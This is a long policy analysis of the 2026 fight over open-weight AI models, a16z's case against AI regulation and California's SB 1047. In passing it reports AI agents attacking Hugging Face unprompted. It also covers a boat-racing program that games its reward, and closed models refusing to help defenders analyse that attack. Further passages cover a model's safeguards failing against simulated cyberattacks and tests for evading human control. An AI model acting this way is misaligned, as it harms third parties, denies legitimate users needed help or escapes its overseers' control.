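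Meta and Palantir were among the early signatories, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. By August 3 more than 270 had signed, including Amazon, SpaceX, a16z, the venture firm General Catalyst and Databricks, a16z's largest holding. Anthropic did not sign. Sacks and others accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business.

### Anthropic's answer

In a post on Anthropic's website on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". One of his two main fears is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. The other is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He argued that banning American companies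 from using Chinese models would prevent none of this, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely attackers. He accepted that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

He asked for three measures instead:

- Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
- Act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.
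- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones.

The first two would also help Anthropic commercially, since they would slow the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with its own. Both fit the fears Amodei describes, so we can infer little from them about which motive matters more. He acknowledges that the testing proposal would need to apply worldwide to be effective. If only the United States required tests, American developers might have to withhold their weights while anyone could still download a Chinese model. That would hurt American open-weight startups and give the public little protection.

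Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also runs a venture fund, had already accused Anthropic in June of using safety arguments to hinder potential competitors (*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, 2026). He objected to limits on using Fable 5 to build competing language models. Anthropic at first weakened the model's answers to such users without telling them, then agreed after a backlash to disclose when it did so. These limits are better evidence of self-protection than Anthropic's absence from the letter, because the company set them itself and they directly affected its rivals.

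### What a16z asks for

Ramaswamy and Perault want use-based regulation for open models, as a16z does for AI in general. They would not ban building or using open tools. They would place disclosure duties on the company that originally trained a model, since others who adapt it may not have the information. They also want public agencies to buy open tools, fund research on them and give startups cheap access to computing.

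Much of their case concerns China. By their figures, 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. They fear that the rest of the world will build on Chinese technology. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), released two days after the letter, Horowitz called open source critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a handful of labs dominated AI.

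A16z and Anthropic both oppose a ban on open weights, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a very capable model before anyone has misused it. A16z's approach works reasonably well against an American company that commits fraud with AI. It seems much weaker against an anonymous hacker abroad, whom American courts may never reach.

### Why closed labs signed

OpenAI and Google backed the letter, which suggests that established labs don't simply support whatever hurts their competitors. The table shows the expected effects of two kinds of restriction.

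| Company or group | Limits on all open weights | Ban on Chinese models only | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups that use others' models | Lose cheap suppliers | Lose some of the cheapest | Many did |
| Nvidia | Loses chip customers | Loses some chip customers | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Lose cloud customers | Lose some cloud customers | Yes |
| American open-weight startups | Lose their product | Lose strong competitors | Several did |
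| Google | Can charge more for models, loses cloud customers | Same, to a lesser degree | Yes |
| OpenAI | Can charge more | Can charge more | Yes |
| Anthropic | Can charge more | Can charge more | No |

Google's signature is easy to explain because it also runs a cloud business. OpenAI's is harder to explain, but Forlini suggests that the company feared a government that decides which models anyone may offer. Officials had already intervened in June over both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models. A lab can reasonably give up some protection from competitors to avoid setting a precedent that officials could use against it.

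OpenAI also gave up very little by signing. The letter never mentions China or Kimi K3, and a company that opposes "premature" restrictions can still support restrictions later. About three weeks later, OpenAI's president, Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that a forthcoming open-weight model seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Amodei had raised a similar concern to explain why he disagreed with parts of the letter.

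OpenAI and Anthropic earn money in much the same way but took opposite public positions, so revenue from closed models cannot explain both positions. Anthropic could have signed as easily as OpenAI did and avoided a week of criticism. Its decision not to sign is some evidence of sincerity, though it also has a reputation for safety to protect with customers and staff.

### The evidence on safety

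The best argument for restricting open-weight models is that they trail closed models by only a few months and can't be recalled once released. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this gap to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards.

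The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* confirmed part of this concern. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

Opponents of restrictions can draw their best figures from the same tests. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, it never achieved the most serious result, gaining the ability to run its own code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

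Later results were less reassuring. Kimi K3 had scored 32% on this set of flaws, and in August Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the House committee, an American frontier lab found in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lab competes with Z.ai, but its finding is consistent with the gap that AISI measured.

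There is also some evidence of real harm. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. These reports can't show whether the attacker would have succeeded with other tools.

Supporters of open weights have an equally concrete example. When agents from OpenAI, a closed lab, attacked Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, which refused on security grounds. It instead used open models, including GLM-5.2, on its own computers (*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, 2026). Closed labs could prevent such refusals by giving vetted defenders fuller access, as OpenAI has begun to do, but defenders would then depend on a supplier's approval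 during an emergency.

The balance between attackers and defenders may be worse for biological weapons than for hacking. Amodei argues that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop. Companies can install a software fix in days, so evidence that open models help defenders against hackers does not carry over to pandemics. The case for testing open models before release is strongest for biological risks, even for someone who accepts all of a16z's arguments about competition.

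### Discouragement without a ban

By mid-October, Washington had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, the House committee found that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance customers wanted, which supports a16z's call for public help. Subsidies for American open models would give startups another cheap supplier and put more pressure on closed labs' prices.

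*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a different approach that the administration was considering. Companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Posting a notice costs almost nothing, but officials hope it would discourage companies from using Chinese models. If it did, closed American labs would gain customers without a ban, much as Ball had predicted. Startups that sell to banks or government agencies would probably have to switch first, because those customers have the most reason to avoid a supplier that worries Washington.

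## The investors' public case against AI regulation

An investor who would lose money from a rule may still have good arguments against it. Andreessen Horowitz has published its arguments against AI regulation since June 2023, first in essays by Marc Andreessen and later in papers by its policy staff. Its conclusion has stayed much the same, but it now writes about AI's dangers very differently.

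### Two essays from 2023

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) predicted that AI would give every child a tireless tutor, speed up science and raise wages. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

The essay deals with five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last. He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He calls the people who fear extinction an apocalypse cult. He writes that big companies and startups should both build as fast as they can, and that the government should not protect the big companies from competitors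 or help the startups. He wants no regulatory barriers to open source.

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) made AI part of a general defence of technology and free markets in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that slowing AI costs lives, and that deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign against technology. He added that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, which is milder than calling them a cult. He also denied that his philosophy was political or utopian, but Meyer (2023) thought it was both in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

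### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen endorses accelerationism in the manifesto, defining it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote in the 1990s about capitalism and technology as a single process that drives itself and escapes human control. Andreessen is more optimistic about this process than Land was, and says the machine serves people.

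Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research. The founders of e/acc, who wrote under pseudonyms such as @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, argued that life and civilisation naturally grow by capturing more energy, and that people should speed up this growth. Even if life and civilisation do grow this way, it doesn't follow that the result is good for people.

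In December 2023, Forbes identified @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then founded Extropic, a startup that designs AI hardware. Andreessen had already named both accounts, along with Land, among the manifesto's "patron saints". Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their social media profiles.

The term does not appear in a16z's main policy papers. Someone can oppose licensing without believing that faster AI development is always better, and most of the firm's later arguments don't depend on that belief.

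### From manifesto to policy brief

In *The Little Tech Agenda* of July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz hardly discussed AI's risks. They listed AI and crypto among the industries that regulators were attacking, and accused big companies of using regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They promised to back any politician who supported startups, regardless of party or other views. They also warned that a proposed tax on unrealised gains would kill the venture capital industry. This was one of the few places where they openly gave a threat to their own business as a reason for their position.

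The policy papers that followed are calmer. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) complained about extreme viewpoints and asked for a simpler, more reasonable way to think about AI policy. Perault, who joined the firm that November, writes about enforcement budgets, disclosure rules and the Constitution.

a16z's position changed most in its roadmap for Congress, where it suggests that a federal office test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and for "the ability to evade human control". In 2023 Andreessen had called the idea that AI might develop a mind of its own and try to kill people a "superstitious handwave".

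The older language has not disappeared. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) still discussed how "doomerism" had captured the debate. On January 1, 2026, a16z reposted a 2023 podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The firm seems to use a different tone with lawmakers than with its followers. In a16z's September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault said that the officials who had favoured strict rules acted in good faith.

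### The case as a whole

Put together, these texts make an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody has shown that AI poses a catastrophic risk.
2. The large labs profit from fear of AI.
3. Rules on development burden small companies most.
4. Delay costs lives.
5. China will not wait.
6. So governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development free.

The conclusion depends most on the first premise. If the risk is large, the other four describe costs that may be worth paying.

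### Is the risk unproven?

Andreessen asked in 2023 what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous. These were fair questions, and safety researchers had few precise answers. They now have better ones for at least some dangers. For example, government testers measure how far a model gets in breaking into a simulated company network and compare the result with those of earlier models.

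His argument that AI has no goals because it is not alive has held up badly. A chess program is not alive either, but it reliably tries to win. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone asking them to.

A16z can reply that an AI able to break into computers is still far from able to kill everyone. The firm's standard is marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other tools. If a chatbot only repeats what is in a public library, restricting it protects nobody. This test is sensible for misuse but works less well for loss of control over AI, because no older technology provides a baseline and the clearest evidence might come only when a disaster happens.

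In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, the podcast's host and Casado found that they disagreed mostly about what to expect from AI, and less about policy. The host reasoned from what current systems can do and how they work, while Casado relied more on historical examples and the complexity of the world. Many past panics about technology were exaggerated, which gives Casado's view some support, but history is weaker evidence about a technology that may soon improve itself.

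That possibility now dominates the debate. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that fears of catastrophe were higher than ever, after a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own AI development and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Much of the evidence for the danger therefore comes from companies that a16z accuses of profiting from fear.

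### Bootleggers and Baptists

In Andreessen's version of Yandle's theory, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open source. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he writes. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, after which the biggest American banks grew larger. Peltzman's explanation, that the law's fixed costs drove out small banks, accounts for much of this growth without any scheming.

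The theory explains why the head of a lab might exaggerate a risk, but it can't show whether he has done so or how large the risk is. Even if a lab gains when people fear AI, judging the risk requires evidence about AI itself.

Andreessen partly accepts this, writing that the Baptists may be right and that impugning people's motives isn't enough. But much of his reply on extinction is again about motives. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, by an investor at the venture firm Point Nine, objects that his essay is full of personal attacks and that the "not alive" sentence is its only argument about the risk itself. This objection overlooks Andreessen's questions about testability but is otherwise fair.

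Andreessen also counts safety researchers as bootleggers because they earn salaries for studying AI risk. Yandle's bootleggers profit because the law closes their competitors' shops. A researcher may benefit from public concern about AI, but gains nothing when a startup fails to get a licence. If being paid for an opinion were enough to discredit it, the opinions of a16z's policy staff would be discredited too.

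The comparison with bootleggers fits the labs only loosely too. Bootleggers ignore the Sunday closing law, while Anthropic would have to obey the rules it proposes. Anthropic's warnings also have not clearly won it the rules it wants. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that its chief executive's proposals have had a chilly reception outside the company. The proposals could still be self-interested even if they fail, and the warnings did not stop Anthropic from listing its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

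### Sacks against Clark

In October 2025, Sacks made the charge personal by attacking Jack Clark's essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark compared the public to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that the shapes turn out to be real creatures when the light goes on. He described himself as a technology optimist who was also deeply afraid.

One of Clark's examples was a boat-racing game from 2016. OpenAI researchers trained a program to score points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, it scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, even as the boat caught fire. Clark argued that a system can pursue a goal its makers never intended, and that this matters more as systems become more capable. His argument directly counters Andreessen's claim that software has no goals.

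Sacks did not address the example but blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups. Clark called the attack perplexing, and Amodei published a longer reply a week later. He cited SB 53's exemptions and said that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by harming them.

The point about customers holds for startups that build products on Claude, since Anthropic loses revenue if they close. But Anthropic could want to protect those startups while holding back others that train their own frontier models and compete with it.

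Clark's essay could also serve his company because describing a product as a mysterious creature advertises its power. Andreessen had accused worried AI developers of this kind of self-promotion in 2023, quoting John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Clark's account of the boat driving in circles is still true, whatever he hoped to gain by mentioning it.

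### The same charge against the investors

Yandle's theory also applies to people who oppose a rule. Here the sincere believers are libertarians and accelerationists, and the profiteers are investors whose companies would earn more without the rule. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs observes that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds, yet never examines his own motives. Andreessen mentions this financial interest in his last paragraph, where he says he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can, but he doesn't treat it as a reason for doubt.

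Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, says the firm's concern for "little tech" never sounded sincere because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies. He also notes how offended Andreessen and Horowitz were that President Biden would not meet them, and concludes that they wanted access and power more than any particular AI policy.

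The firm's partners and staff have answered the charge of self-interest in several ways. Casado gave the most candid answer in December 2024, when he said of SB 1047 that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias" (Fortune, 2024). He thought he should have a voice in the conversation but not drive it, admitted that he had been driving it in this case, and hoped that academics and technologists would take over.

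Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, says the firm's interests match those of the United States because its startups create jobs and strengthen national security. He admits on the a16z podcast that this sounds like "pitching my book", an expression for talking up one's own investments. Perault repeats the firm's point about its long-lived funds. Both claims are partly true, but they don't cover profitable products that harm people who never bought them.

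In the manifesto, Andreessen gives a more ambitious answer, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and society gets the rest. But if AI creates $10 trillion of value, 2% is $200 billion, which is more than enough to bias an investor. The figure also covers only benefits, and a technology's creators may bear an equally small share of the damage.

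McCune also counters that wealthy backers of effective altruism spent ten years influencing think tanks and non-profits, and that their spending far exceeds the AI industry's. He gives no figures. Even if he is right about the money, that would show only that both sides have paid advocates.

### The burden on small companies

The third premise is the best supported, within the limits described earlier. Fixed costs weigh more on small firms unless a size threshold exempts them. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* adds that a startup facing several state laws has to take engineers off its product to comply, and that a patchwork of such laws could "cripple Little Tech".

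When lawmakers tell Perault not to worry about a rule because its thresholds limit it to three to five companies, he takes them to be assuming that the frontier will only ever have three to five companies. McCune says that Biden administration officials told the firm much the same in a meeting he attended, and that they wanted to control those companies tightly. This is one side's account, but it helps explain why the firm distrusts rules that don't affect most of its startups.

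This worry, like his warning about a regulated monopoly, applies much more to licensing than to a reporting rule, which doesn't limit how many companies may build frontier models.

In its March 2025 advice to the White House, a16z wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups, which also complicates its argument that large companies shut startups out. The claim is hard to believe unless a16z counts OpenAI and Anthropic as startups, and they are now the incumbents it wants to keep from writing the rules.

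### Delay costs lives

If a cure found with AI comes a year later than it could have, people die in that year. Supporters of regulation sometimes forget this because nobody can name the victims. The firm's best historical example is nuclear power. McCune says the United States built only two or three new plants in the fifty years after it set up its nuclear regulators, which nobody had intended. Andreessen calls this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. High construction costs and cheap gas also held nuclear power back, but regulation probably did real harm.

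Counting only the deaths that delay causes is a mistake, because delay may also prevent deaths. Suppose that faster AI would save a million lives a year, so a one-year delay would cause a million deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save a million lives on average, and the two effects would cancel. The delay would save lives overall only if it reduced the risk by more than that.

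Andreessen assumes that the reduction is close to zero when he uses the word "murder," so this premise depends on the first one. It also depends on what a rule delays. A safety test for the most capable new models would not necessarily delay a hospital that wants to use a model already on the market.

### China will not wait

In 2023 Andreessen proposed taking Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union with China: "We win, they lose." McCune says that if the United States had regulated AI as it regulated nuclear power, it would lose to China. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* argues that legal uncertainty already discourages open-source releases and pushes American developers towards Chinese models.

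How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. If the lead is four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking, a one-month safety test would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it, while a two-year pause would last several times longer than the lead itself. The premise is therefore a strong argument against a long American pause but a fairly weak one against a short test.

Some of the people who fear China most still want limits on AI development. Amodei shares the fear but favours chip controls and safety tests. A16z's staff say they have spent most of their time on model regulation instead of chip controls, and they oppose export limits that might cover American open-source models. But anyone in China can download an open American model, so opposing those limits gives up part of the lead that the firm wants to protect. McCune replies that Chinese developers have strong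 models anyway, and that if America restricts its products, other countries will build on Chinese ones. That is plausible, but it supports spreading American technology more than staying ahead.

The premise does not support the investors' case if the danger is that nobody can control a very advanced AI, because it would then matter little which country builds it first.

### Punishing use and leaving development free

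a16z bases its conclusion on comparisons with older technology. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the firm argues, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how factories make hammers. It says Congress likewise helped the early internet grow without regulating its underlying technical protocols, and punished people who used websites to break the law.

Perault's best example is Colorado's AI law, which makes companies decide whether they use AI in a high-risk way and, if so, usually write an assessment of its effects. One alternative would simply have confirmed that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. That would cost a startup less and target discrimination directly. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that biased software was responsible, and the assessment might have provided the evidence. The firm would address this problem by giving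 prosecutors money and technical training.

The hammer is a poor comparison for the most dangerous models. A hammer can't kill thousands of people at once, and it does nothing unless someone picks it up. Governments do regulate how companies make products that can do great damage, such as aircraft, medicines and explosives, because punishing someone after a disaster doesn't undo it, and because the threat of prison doesn't deter a terrorist who expects to die.

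In reply to this objection, Perault says that preventing harm in advance resembles surveillance of people who might commit a crime, which most of us would find frightening. But a model has no privacy or presumption of innocence to violate, and testing one is more like crash-testing a car. His better reply is that a test may impose costs on startups without preventing the harm, though whether it does depends on the test.

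He also concedes that existing law is "probably not where we end". That concession and the roadmap's proposal for government testing put the firm closer to Anthropic than either side's rhetoric suggests. Both would have experts test whether models can help with biological attacks or escape human control. Anthropic would let the government block a model that presents a significant risk of catastrophe. The a16z roadmap says only that policy should respond to the experts' findings in proportion to the evidence, and it does not propose a power to stop a release.

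### Investors who disagree

Some AI investors disagree with Andreessen about the risks. The Point Nine investor agrees with him entirely about the benefits and is excited to fund startups in education and health care, but wants the industry to take seriously the risk that a powerful AI could pursue the wrong goals. *Why AI May Not Save the World* calls Andreessen's treatment of the dangers too simple, even though the investor in private companies who wrote it is "massively bullish" on AI and thinks it might let people live almost indefinitely.

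Reid Hoffman, a venture investor and Microsoft director, defended Anthropic after Sacks's attack and called it "one of the good guys". In April 2023, two months before Andreessen's first essay, Ian Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI startups, argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race towards what he called God-like AI. The British government then chose him to lead the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

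## The fight over California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to stop the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. Investors and labs argued over it for the next seven months. They all took positions on the same bill, with known thresholds and penalties, so those positions are better evidence of their motives than their general statements about regulation. But Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and some critics kept attacking provisions he had already changed or removed.

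### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the computing threshold every year, but it could not change the cost threshold, which would rise only with inflation.

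A separate threshold applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

Before a developer could train a covered model, the bill required it to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangers, including those that later modifications might create, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it, leaving out only trade secrets and other sensitive material.

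The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer also had to get a yearly independent audit from 2026 and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it.

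SB 1047 would have let a developer decide for itself whether a model's risk was unreasonable and release the model without waiting for official approval. If the developer decided badly, the attorney general could have sued. The California State Assembly analysis of June 2024 pointed out that this was not a licensing regime.

The maximum civil penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum for a first violation was $10 million, ten times the maximum in New York's later law. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

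One clause of SB 1047 could have made a developer's owners liable for more than they had invested, which is normally the most that shareholders can lose. It directed courts to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably designed their corporate structure to avoid liability, and if that structure obstructed the recovery of penalties or damages. A large technology company that put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money might have met both conditions. A venture fund that bought 10% of an independent startup almost certainly would not have, so the clause gave venture investors little reason to oppose the bill. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, mentioned the clause in its letter on the bill.

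The bill also protected whistleblowers. Employees could go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they had good reason to think that their employer was breaking the safety rules, or that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no law had been broken. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill partly for this reason. He believed such a law would have prevented or quickly exposed a 2022 incident in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters about the bill but said little about these protections.

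### What changed in August 2024

Wiener made his largest concessions on August 15. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the version an Assembly committee considered in June with the final text.

| Provision | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
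| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury |
| Civil penalties | Possible for any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Fine-tuning threshold | Computing only | Computing and $10 million |
| Shutdown duty | "A covered model" | A covered model "controlled by a developer" |
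| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered most to developers. Reasonable assurance is close to a guarantee, and nobody can guarantee that a stranger will never misuse a model. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, requires a developer to behave as a sensible person would. A court could consider the quality of the developer's safety plan and how the plan compared with those of similar developers.

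Several of these changes came from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California AI Legislation*, the company asked Wiener to drop the new division, the references to perjury, and penalties for violations that caused no harm or imminent risk, and he agreed to all three. Anthropic also asked him to drop a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model, but he kept it.

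### Did the bill cover startups?

More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by Y Combinator, opposing the bill. On July 1, Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later, disclosing that its funds had invested in nearly 100 AI companies and giving three reasons why the bill would cover startups.

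The first was that many AI startups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill's threshold applied to computing spending on a single model, not to money raised. A startup that spent $40 million on each of three models would have had no duties, while one that spent $110 million on one model would have had all of them, even with no customers, because SB 1047 had no revenue threshold. So Wiener's "not startups" was also too broad, though the exceptions were a handful of very well-funded companies.

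The firm also argued that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, since the bill mentioned modified copies without setting a minimum size. This was a misreading in both June and August. The bill imposed its safety duties on the "developer", meaning whoever originally trained the model or fine-tuned it enough to cross the threshold. It mentioned modified copies because the original developer had to consider what others might do with its model.

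The third reason, that the thresholds would cover more companies over time, was a good objection to the version the state Senate passed in May. That version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and ever cheaper models would have reached that level as methods improved. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that Wiener removed this language in June and added the $100 million threshold, which reversed the effect. If the price of computing halves, a model that once cost $100 million to train costs $50 million, and its developer is exempt. The article says the change might even make the bill ineffective.

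Andreessen Horowitz did not accept that the dollar threshold solved the problem. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview on the firm's website, Anjney Midha, then a partner there, said it had "the same fundamental flaws" and asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The committee's version of the bill from that month had already settled most of these questions by counting only computing costs, though it was less clear about failed runs.

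The investors had a stronger case on fine-tuning. In July the fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. That much computing cost about $30 million at 2024 prices, so few startups were close to the threshold. But prices were falling, and officials could have lowered the threshold starting in 2027. The August amendment solved this by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million, a figure that officials could not change.

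In an August 6 letter, NVCA (2024) wrote that compliance weighs most on small teams. That is true of teams a law covers, but the letter did not mention the bill's $100 million threshold for coverage. It also objected to a requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which was no longer in the June version of the bill. The letter also used the bill's old title, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysis of the March text.

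Opponents who accepted that most startups were exempt could still argue that the bill would hurt those startups indirectly. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators by a coalition of trade groups after the August amendments, warned that startups would lose the chance to build on the newest models. This was the better argument, and it depended mostly on how the bill would affect open-weight models.

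### Would founders go to prison?

Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was not true of any version of the bill. Until August, the bill would have made a senior officer certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a deliberate lie. Wiener pointed out that a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not be perjury.

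Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument. The certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, which is a matter of judgement. An officer who left out an unlikely danger might fear investigation by a prosecutor, even if a conviction was improbable. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, as they do in financial disclosures, making the certificates less useful. This prediction seems right, and it was a good reason to change the wording.

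Wiener amended the bill in August so that it created no new crime, though lying in a document submitted to a public agency could still be an offence under existing law, as it is for any business. Before the amendment, critics could accurately have warned that executives who knowingly lied to the state about safety might be prosecuted, but that warning would probably have frightened fewer founders into signing a letter.

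### Would it have banned open source?

Wiener's critics said that a developer that had published its model's weights could not comply with the shutdown duty. He answered that the duty had never applied to copies outside the developer's control, and that he had recently amended the bill to make this "crystal clear".

The June text did not make clear whether a developer had to be able to shut down copies it no longer controlled. It defined a full shutdown as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all modified versions "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the limit on control applied only to the last item. Wiener could have replied that the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so downloaded copies fell under the last item and its limit. Both readings were possible, and a company about to publish a $100 million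 model would not want to rely on the favourable one. The final text added "controlled by a developer" to the second item, so the objection no longer held.

The possibility of liability for modified models was a more serious obstacle. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but anyone who downloads one can cheaply train it to help. As the bill stood in July, Meta would have had to give reasonable assurance that neither its model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk. Understanding AI concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by withholding the weights. Startups would then have lost a free model that they could not afford to train themselves. This loss was also the main fear described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

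The August amendments weakened this objection without removing it. Besides the change to reasonable care, the final bill covered only harm that the developer's own work had caused or materially enabled. If a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without Llama, Meta would not be responsible. A week later, the Chamber of Commerce wrote that the bill still held developers liable for any harm from a modified model, whatever other people did. That was no longer accurate, and may never have been. But the bill could still have stopped some releases. If Meta's tests had shown that $20,000 of fine-tuning would turn its model into a real help for someone making a biological weapon, publishing it might well have counted as a failure to take reasonable care.

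Some supporters thought that was the purpose of the bill. Understanding AI saw the logic for truly existential risks but doubted it for ordinary ones. A model that helps with one $500 million cyberattack may also prevent several others by finding software flaws, and it was unclear whether a court would credit the developer for that.

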